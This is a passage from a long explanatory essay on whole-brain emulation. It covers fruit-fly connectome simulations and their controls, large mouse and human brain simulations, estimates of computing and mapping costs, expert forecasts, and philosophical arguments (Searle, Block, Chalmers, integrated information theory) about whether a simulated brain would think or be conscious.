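The FlyWire map stops at the neck. In September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and other institutions published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Its 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons that move the legs. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports sex differences in wiring in 12 percent of the male's brain neurons.

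Within days, programmers had connected the simulated nervous system to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth made it play the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity operates the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

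For the simulated fly brain to play Doom, a programmer had to choose which neurons a picture of a monster would stimulate and which neurons would fire the gun, because nothing in a fly's brain corresponds to either. The dopamine signal can't train the network unless the simulation also includes a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, which a connectome doesn't contain.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but makes little use of what it sees. The demonstration's creator said the fly had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connection strengths themselves. Mineault says the connectome is then irrelevant.

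*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was laid out according to a fly's connectome and trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated body. This shows that a network with a fly's wiring can learn to walk, but not that the wiring would produce walking without training.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

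In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic walking proves little. They connected a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a physics model of a fly's body, and the combined model walked realistically. The worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The researchers mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else. They left the worm's wiring unchanged, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. An artificial neural network, the decoder, then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only the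 decoder, using reinforcement learning, to reproduce the leg movements of real flies.

The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons also showed rhythmic activity in time with the steps, because signals from the moving legs kept driving them.

To see why this works, let *s* be the readings from the fly's sensors, and let *F* be some function that turns these readings into suitable forces for walking. The worm's network turns *s* into some pattern of activity, *W*(*s*). The decoder *D* then only has to satisfy

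*D*(*W*(*s*)) ≈ *F*(*s*)

If *W* gives clearly different patterns whenever the legs need different forces, a large enough decoder can learn to undo the scrambling and supply the skill of walking itself. This holds whether *W* is a fly's brain, a worm's brain or a random network, as in reservoir computing. The real network also retains traces of earlier readings, which give the decoder more information.

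A simulated fly can move realistically without a connectome. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, which introduced the body that Brunton's team used, a trained artificial network replaced the nervous system and made the fly both walk and fly realistically.

This seriously weakens the case for treating lifelike behaviour as proof of a faithful emulation. The sphinx reproduces a fly's walk even though its brain and sensory connections are wrong and its decoder matches nothing in either animal.

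Brunton and colleagues say that a random network would do equally well, but they did not report testing one. One group of reviewers asked for this control in the reviews that the journal eLife published alongside *The digital sphinx*. Other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Steering by sight might be harder to get from a worm's brain. The experiment therefore shows that walking is weak evidence of a simulation's fidelity to the brain, and that a less repetitive behaviour might be better evidence.

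### Better tests

One of the reviewers also asked how the researchers could have known that their model was useless if they hadn't built it to be useless. They could have replaced the worm's connectome with a random one and trained the decoder again. If the fly still walked, the walking would not depend on the worm's wiring. They could also have silenced neurons whose role biologists know and compared the effect with that of silencing the same neurons in a living animal. Or they could have tested the model in situations the decoder had never trained on, such as a sudden push or an uneven floor.

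In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran several controls of this kind on a model with no trained parts. They used a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the rule and settings from Shiu's model. One fixed rule converts smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another converts the network's output into walking and turning in NeuroMechFly's body.

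Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of smell behind walls.

| Version of the fly | Share of smell sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Original leg commands replayed from a rotated start, without feedback from the senses | 2% |

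The difference between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks that the fly's wiring finds the food, because the researchers wrote the rule that sets which way the fly turns. The rule compares the smell on the left and right, then multiplies the difference by a number called the valence. The connectome supplies only this number, which measures whether the mushroom body's output favours approach or avoidance.

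The valence was normally 1.41. In a simpler arena with three sources, the team fixed it at 1.44, regardless of the network's activity. Flies without a mushroom body then reached all three sources every time, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average, up from 0.10. So a single constant could replace most of the wiring's contribution to finding food. In the run where the team recorded every neuron, rewiring also reduced the share of active mushroom body neurons from 77 percent to 2 percent. A fairer control would be a rewired network adjusted to be about as active as the original.

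Minnick and colleagues learned more about the wiring from tests outside the body. They wrote down what would count as success, then activated 15 pathways whose function biologists know. Seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of the synapses onto its target.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the model it failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, the two cells are also connected by gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions, the pathway worked.

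Steering went wrong for a different reason. Living flies turn towards the side on which a neuron called DNa02 is active, partly because the neuron shortens the steps of the legs on that side. When the model had no background activity, there was no activity for DNa02 to reduce, so the simulated fly turned the wrong way. When the smell sensors supplied some background activity, activating the right-hand DNa02 turned the fly to the right.

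These tests can show which parts of a model are faithful, but each has limits. A rewired control shows that wiring matters, but not that the model uses it as the fly does. Correct predictions about individual neurons are better evidence that it does, especially when nobody knew the answer beforehand, as with the Ir94e neurons.

### Learning and memory

Shiu's model cannot learn, because its synapses never change. Lappalainen's model stops changing once its training ends. That training represents whatever process gives real cells their properties, not a fly's experience. According to Eon Systems, its virtual fly also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states. Hunger, for example, changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

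Minnick and colleagues added one kind of learning. Flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with something unpleasant because certain synapses in the mushroom body weaken when dopamine arrives. The team wrote a rule for this weakening and trained simulated flies by pairing a smell with a punishment signal. Before training, all 20 flies walked to the source of the smell, and afterwards none did.

But flies that received the punishment without the smell also avoided the smell, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. In the model, about 68 percent of the mushroom body's main cells fired for any smell, and nearly as many could keep firing with no smell. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 percent respond to a given smell. The researchers then cut one class of synapses to 15 percent of its strength. This change, like the learning rule, did not come from the wiring diagram. Fewer cells fired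 as a result, and only flies that had received the smell and the punishment together avoided the smell.

Memory is a harder test than learning. To find out whether a simulation preserves memories, researchers would have to teach a fly something, map its brain and check whether the simulated fly remembered it. None of these projects ran this experiment, which would be the most direct test for people who hope to preserve an individual's mind.

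Shiu's model is a borderline candidate for an emulation under the minimum criteria set by Zanichelli and colleagues. It has about 91 percent as many neurons as the finished FlyWire map, which meets the full survey's threshold of 90 percent but not the online summary's threshold of 95 percent. It runs on the timescale of spikes, but all its neurons have the same electrical settings, so it barely represents the diversity of cell types.

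Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has emulated a fly and that the videos are poor evidence that anyone is close. The best predictions are also limited to short reactions to a known stimulus, such as extending the proboscis for sugar, and don't cover a fly's behaviour over a whole day.

Supporters of brain emulation can fairly say that a model built from a wiring diagram, a few standard measurements and one fitted number predicted previously unknown facts about living flies, and that some of its failures disappeared when researchers added a missing connection or some background activity. But biologists could already recognise the errors that those repairs fixed. It would be a stronger result if a repaired model correctly predicted how flies behave in experiments nobody has yet done.

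## Simulations of mouse and human brains

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse or human brain like the one that fly modellers can start from. Supercomputers can nevertheless already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He had led the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Switzerland, since 2005. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* describes the project's first major result, a 2015 simulation of a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons, so the simulation covered less than 0.02 percent of them.

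The neurons had realistic branches and ion channels, but the team had no map of the real synapses. It placed digital copies of measured neurons in a virtual block of tissue and looked for places where their branches touched. The branches touched in far more places than a real cortex has synapses, so a program removed most of these contacts until the numbers matched measurements. The simulated tissue reproduced several known patterns of firing, but it had no body and did not learn. Before the project ended in 2024, the simulation had grown to 4.2 million neurons, still only part of a rat's cortex.

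In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion, and Markram also led this project at first. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and simulating a whole human brain was no longer its main goal. By 2023 the project had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and EBRAINS, a shared collection of data and software for brain research.

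EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. The model is small because it represents each area of the cortex by a one-square-millimetre patch. Futurism writes that the Human Brain Project fell largely flat, which is fair if one judges it by Markram's forecast. The data he needed were still missing after the necessary computers arrived, a few years late.

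### The largest simulations

Other groups simplified the neurons so that they could simulate more of them. In 2013 Markus Diesmann and colleagues simulated about 1 percent of the human brain's network on Japan's K computer. They wanted to test their software. According to RIKEN (2013), the institute that houses the machine, they connected the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain. TOP500's *Software breakthrough paves the way for full brain simulations on exascale supercomputers* explains that the size of such simulations depended mostly on memory, not speed. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a 2012 IBM simulation that had far more neurons but only about 250 synapses for each, compared with 6,000 in Diesmann's.

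The most detailed of the large simulations is a model of the mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, it tracks voltages and ion flows in many compartments of each neuron while the brain is at rest. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners, says the model has 86 interconnected brain regions. GeekWire reports that the team used two of the Allen Institute's databases, one on cell types and one on connections. The connections database shows which regions send fibres to which, but not which cells connect, so a program had to fill in the individual synapses. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

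Some news reports suggested that researchers had done something similar for the human cortex, but the human-scale network was an extrapolation. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes running a randomly connected network of 230 million neurons on Leonardo, an Italian machine. Futurism wrote that the team had shown that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. The network run on Leonardo was about 1 percent of that size.

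The team used only four graphics processors to find out how much memory larger networks would need. In their method, each processor builds its share of the network without communicating with the others, so four could build their shares without the rest of the network existing. No neurons fired, so the tests could not show how fast the full network would run. Diesmann, a team member, thinks size matters because large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones".

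In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier Chinese simulation, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), also had 86 billion neurons but about half as many synapses.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computing time per simulated second | Source of the wiring |
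|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM network, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 6.5 minutes | Map of macaque brain regions |
| Diesmann's network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer | 40 minutes | Random |
| Patches of 32 macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 seconds | Anatomical data, with individual synapses filled in |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 seconds | Map of mouse brain regions, with individual synapses filled in |
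| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine | Not reported | Brain scans, with individual synapses drawn at random |

The macaque model is also from Golosio and colleagues. Feng and colleagues report that their main simulation took just under 50 minutes of computation, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered.

### How human is the human-scale model?

Feng and colleagues took the layout of their model from magnetic resonance scans. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used diffusion scans, which show the direction of nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to those in another. A program then generated the individual connections at random, along with their strengths and delays.

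A table of connections between all these blocks has about 400 million entries. The model has 100 trillion synapses, or 250,000 for each entry, so almost none of its detailed wiring comes from measurements.

The program doesn't need to store the synapses, because it can recreate a neuron's synapses with a random number generator each time the neuron fires. The generator produces the same synapses whenever it starts from the same number. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. But the method works only because the synapses are random and never change, so it could not recreate the synapses of a real person, which no short formula describes, or synapses that change as the brain learns. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

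All the neurons follow a leaky integrate-and-fire rule like the one in Shiu's fly model, with random background input. As evidence of realistic activity, Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks in a normal brain and in an epileptic one. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not match functional brain scans well.

The model has no senses or body, and there is little reason to expect it to be intelligent. Shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu's model destroyed even a simple feeding reflex, so random wiring is very unlikely to produce language or reasoning. The model also fails the minimum standard for an emulation, because its wiring is not constrained by an accurate connectome.

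### How much computing a human brain needs

A rough calculation shows what it would take to simulate a human brain with simple neurons and real wiring. For each synapse, the computer has to store which neuron it leads to. That takes 37 bits, because 36 bits can label only 69 billion neurons. Another 11 bits for the strength and delay make 48 bits, or 6 bytes:

10¹⁴ synapses × 6 bytes = 600 terabytes

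Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to process the signal at all of its synapses. If neurons fire between 1 and 10 times a second on average, and each signal takes about 10 operations, this comes to

10¹⁴ × (1 to 10) × 10 = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

Updating the neurons themselves a thousand times a second, with 10 operations each time, adds about 10¹⁵.

Large machines already exceed this. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that the LineShine supercomputer sustains 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a standard benchmark. That is about 200 times the upper figure. LineShine also has about 13,000 terabytes of memory.

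In practice, a brain simulation can use only a small part of this speed, because spikes are tiny messages that go to thousands of places, and a supercomputer's network works best with large messages. The messages in Feng and colleagues' simulation averaged 357 bytes, but the network needs several thousand bytes at a time to approach its full speed. The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1 percent of LineShine's benchmark speed.

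Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their online summary that simulating a human brain would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, over four times LineShine's speed. Such estimates are very uncertain. For a mouse brain, the summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the full survey gives only about 10¹⁴.

The computing requirements are much larger if every neuron needs a detailed model. Fugaku carried out an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when simulating the 9 million neurons of the mouse cortex, and needed 32 seconds for each simulated second. That is about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. Replacing each neuron with a small trained network, such as the 8,000-parameter ELM neuron, might take less computation. At two operations per parameter every millisecond, this network needs 16 million operations per neuron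 for each simulated second.

| Model of each neuron | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons | Share of LineShine's benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | Less than 1% |
| Trained network with 8,000 parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 60% |
| Many compartments, as in the mouse cortex | 2.2 × 10²¹ | About 1,000 times the full speed |

The last figure is probably too high, because about four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small cells with few branches. For the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone, the figure falls to about 190 times LineShine's speed. An emulation doesn't have to run in real time, but if it ran 1,000 times slower, it would take nearly three years to simulate one day.

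### The cost of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain emulations is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. They estimate that the cost of mapping neural wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, for the original worm connectome of 1986, to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Their online summary shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030.

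The summary also sets budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. To stay within them, researchers would have to map each of a mouse's 70 million neurons for about $14 and each human neuron for about $1.16. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

The fall from $16,500 to $100 took nearly 40 years. At the same average rate, reaching $1.16 would take about 34 more years, so the projection for 2030 assumes much faster progress. The cost per neuron may also be misleading because microscopes scan volume, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,000 to 3,600 times the volume.

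The largest detailed map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human cortex, but they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey.

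Storing the images of a whole human brain would be a problem in itself. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, or a petabyte of data at one byte per point. A human brain has a volume of over a million cubic millimetres, so its images would fill over a million petabytes. AI compression can reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

People would also have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons. This took 33 person-years for the fly connectome, which has about 140,000 neurons. At that rate, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. AI has recently reduced some kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. Another method makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode, so a program can match pieces of the same cell even across a gap.

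### Recording a living brain

A preserved brain does not change, so researchers can take years to slice and scan it. Recording activity is harder because the brain has to be alive. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't see far into a large brain, and electrodes detect only the neurons close to them. The largest recordings from mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in patients, and only in tiny areas.

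Zanichelli and colleagues say that the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 70 years, and they warn that physical limits may stop the growth long before then.

Modellers would therefore have to infer what most human neurons do from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in worms, flies and zebrafish, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying the results to mammals. The Allen Institute also expects that scientists will have to fill gaps this way, however much computing power they have.

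Sceptics such as Landgrebe and Smith could most easily attack this part of the plan, because rules learned from flies may not work for people. But no law of physics prevents researchers from measuring the relevant molecules in preserved tissue. The plan fails only if those molecules and the wiring together don't determine a neuron's behaviour closely enough. Researchers can test this first in small animals.

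Researchers at Stanford University are taking a different approach. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. A model trained this way might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film, for example, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation because it would not represent individual neurons.

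### When might it happen?

The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect to emulate a fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and it puts a human emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. They suggest that a human emulation project, in about a decade or more, would cost over $10 billion and require an international coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN.

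Neuroscientists in general expect brain emulation to take much longer. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of about 300 of them. The median forecasts were 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Even the worm forecast is a decade or more later than the Allen Institute's dates for the fly. People who work on emulation know more about the latest methods, but they also have incentives to be optimistic, as Markram did.

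Trained AI will probably reach human level before brain emulations do, if either does. Language models can now prove new theorems, while nobody has emulated a fly's brain. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations would probably come first, because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. But engineers can also train a neural network without understanding how it will think, and the data are far easier to get. People have already written the text that language models learn from, whereas nobody has measured the synapses of a whole human brain.

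Such AI could also make emulation happen sooner, for example by tracing neurons, designing experiments and learning to predict a cell's behaviour from its molecules. But it could not remove the need for physical work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI has already made proofreading about as cheap as imaging for pieces of mammalian brain of around a cubic millimetre. If each accounts for half the cost, free proofreading would only halve the total. Getting from $100 per neuron to $1.16 requires an 86-fold reduction, so somebody would also have to build much faster and cheaper microscopes.

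## Whether a simulated brain would think

A working emulation of a human brain would answer questions, make jokes and solve problems as the original person would. It would be an AGI, because an AGI only has to match people at intellectual tasks. But some philosophers deny that it would understand anything, and others deny that it would feel anything. Nobody can build such an emulation yet, so these philosophers rely mostly on thought experiments.

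### The man and the water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he received. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

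Some AI researchers objected that the program could instead simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the pipes produce an answer in Chinese. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle says the pipes don't either. Searle argues that such a simulation copies only the pattern of firing and leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

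One response is that the man is only part of the system, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answers that the man could memorise the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a system running inside another can have properties that the outer one lacks. For example, when a phone runs a program that imitates an old games console, the game can crash while the phone keeps working. Searle finds it absurd that a man and some pipes could jointly understand Chinese, but his argument works only if the reader shares that reaction.

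The intuition that the pipes wouldn't understand Chinese may come from picturing a system that is far too small. Even with very simple neurons, simulating one second of human brain activity takes at least 10¹⁵ operations. A man who did one operation per second without resting would need about 32 million years to do that many. This makes people's intuitions about the pipes weak evidence, though it doesn't show that the pipes would understand Chinese.

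Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He says an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, perhaps even with different chemistry. He doesn't say which powers are needed, and leaves that to experiment.

### Storms and sums

Searle also remarks that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". He sees no more reason to expect simulated understanding to be real understanding.

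The comparison works for things that people define by their physical effects, but not for everything. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, its answer of 12 is as good as a real calculator's. A simulated chess player can beat a real one, and a simulated mathematician's proof would have to pass the same checks as anyone else's.

Planning a route, translating a letter and finding a proof all produce information, and a simulation can produce the same information. But a simulation of pain may not hurt, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar distinction between intelligence and consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be actual intelligence. A system is conscious if there is something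 it is like to be that system, and Seth says a simulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness.

Searle says that even when a computer does sums, it has no idea that the "4" it types means 4, and that people supply the meaning. On this view, a simulated doctor could make every diagnosis correctly without understanding any of them. This lack of understanding would matter a great deal to a philosopher of mind, but it would not stop engineers from building an AGI.

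In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) criticise the storm comparison for a different reason. They argue that how people interpret a computer's numbers partly determines whether it is simulating a brain, but not whether its internal states affect each other as a brain's states do. If consciousness depends only on this organisation, a simulation that really has it is conscious. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they don't try to prove that consciousness depends only on this organisation. But they are right that an opponent has to say what the simulation lacks, because calling it a simulation doesn't show that it isn't conscious.

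### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on.

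The machine would pass any hour-long Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems.

Nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives

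(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks, that version still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to give sensible replies, his machine would have it. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it hardly weakens behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A real machine that copes with long, unpredictable conversations can't be looking up every reply in a table, so it must be doing something more sophisticated. Short or predictable tests are less convincing because, as Block points out, a smaller table and a few tricks might be enough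 to imitate a bored or rambling person.

A brain emulation also differs from the table internally. If researchers weakened the synapses that store one of its memories, its later answers should change as the person's would. The table contains nothing that corresponds to those synapses. Such tests could also expose a model like the digital sphinx, which walked like a fly but had a worm's brain.

Block doubts that every brain simulation would think. He imagines a robot whose computer holds a description of your psychology and calculates what you would say. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual about you. When someone asks the robot in English for its favourite philosopher, the tiny person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, but understands neither the question nor the answer.

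Block calls his argument incomplete and warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. In a footnote he adds that some systems of this kind would be intelligent, but that the robot isn't because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. An emulation is an attempt to reproduce those relations, so the case for its intelligence is much stronger than the case for the robot's.

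### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers's argument that people will be able to emulate the brain was about behaviour. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that conscious experience would survive the copying too. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. The thought experiment goes like this:

1. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Tiny converters translate between the brain's chemical signals and the chip's digital ones.
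2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, so those two no longer need converters between them.
3. They continue until your whole brain is silicon. You behave normally throughout, because every part still does the same job.
4. Suppose the silicon brain has no experiences. Then your consciousness either vanished suddenly at some point or gradually faded.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron switched off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. Nothing else in nature seems to work like this.
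6. If it faded, then at some stage you were watching a basketball game and praising the players' bright red uniforms, while seeing only a dull pink. You were conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything you felt.

Chalmers finds both outcomes much less plausible than the silicon brain being conscious. He extends the argument to Searle's room. Tiny people could replace the neurons, then gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He concludes that the whole system would have experiences, though the person inside wouldn't share them.

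Chalmers argues that the experiences would also be the same. He imagines a switch that swaps part of your brain for an equivalent silicon circuit. If silicon made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance" before your eyes, but you would never notice, because your brain would process everything as before. He accepts that neither thought experiment is a proof.

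Searle describes a more frightening version of the fading. In it, you realise you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in your head would produce this horror, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

Opponents more often reject the premise that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Seth discusses several reasons, drawing on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties its signalling to its metabolism. If the chips changed the brain's behaviour, the thought experiment would give no reason to think consciousness survived.

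Chalmers accepts that his principle wouldn't apply in this case, since it only covers systems with the same organisation. But these objections are stronger against replacing neurons with chips than against simulating a brain in software, because a program can treat the concentration of nitric oxide at each point as one more number to update. This might require a lot more computing power, but it isn't a new kind of obstacle.

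Block has argued that the thought experiment begs the question even if the chips are perfect. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on biological material will expect it to change as the material does. Seth adds that people can fail to notice changes in their experience. Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, looks for a way to reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting that experience fades. His reply assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, and he considers this assumption the reply's greatest weakness.

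None of these objections to perfect chips concerns intelligence as Seth defines it, because the thought experiment assumes that the silicon brain can do everything the original could.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect each other as a whole. In a simple example, two units can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If you know both states, you can predict both next states with certainty, but if you cut the connections between the units, you can no longer predict either. If each unit copied only its own last state, cutting between them would change nothing, so they would be two separate systems. IIT's measure, Φ, applies roughly this idea to larger systems.

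In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied integrated information theory (IIT) to small networks of on-off units and to a simple computer that simulated them perfectly. According to the theory, the computer did not have the same experience as the network it simulated, whatever the network's function. They conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience.

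The reason is the hardware, since each part of an ordinary computer chip connects directly to only a few others. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suspect that the machine would therefore divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT implies that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected each other much as a natural brain's do.

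Murray Shanahan uses gradual replacement to challenge integrated information theory (IIT) in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Supporters of IIT can accept that a brain made of separate, suitably connected chips is conscious. But if engineers then moved the chips' work into a single ordinary computer, one chip at a time, IIT implies that consciousness would have to disappear at some point, even though the person would go on describing it as vividly as ever.

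IIT has other strange consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large but very simple arrangement of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that even a simple grid could be conscious. Most people would count this against the theory, though intuitions about grids may be no more reliable than intuitions about water pipes.

### Living bodies and simulated ones

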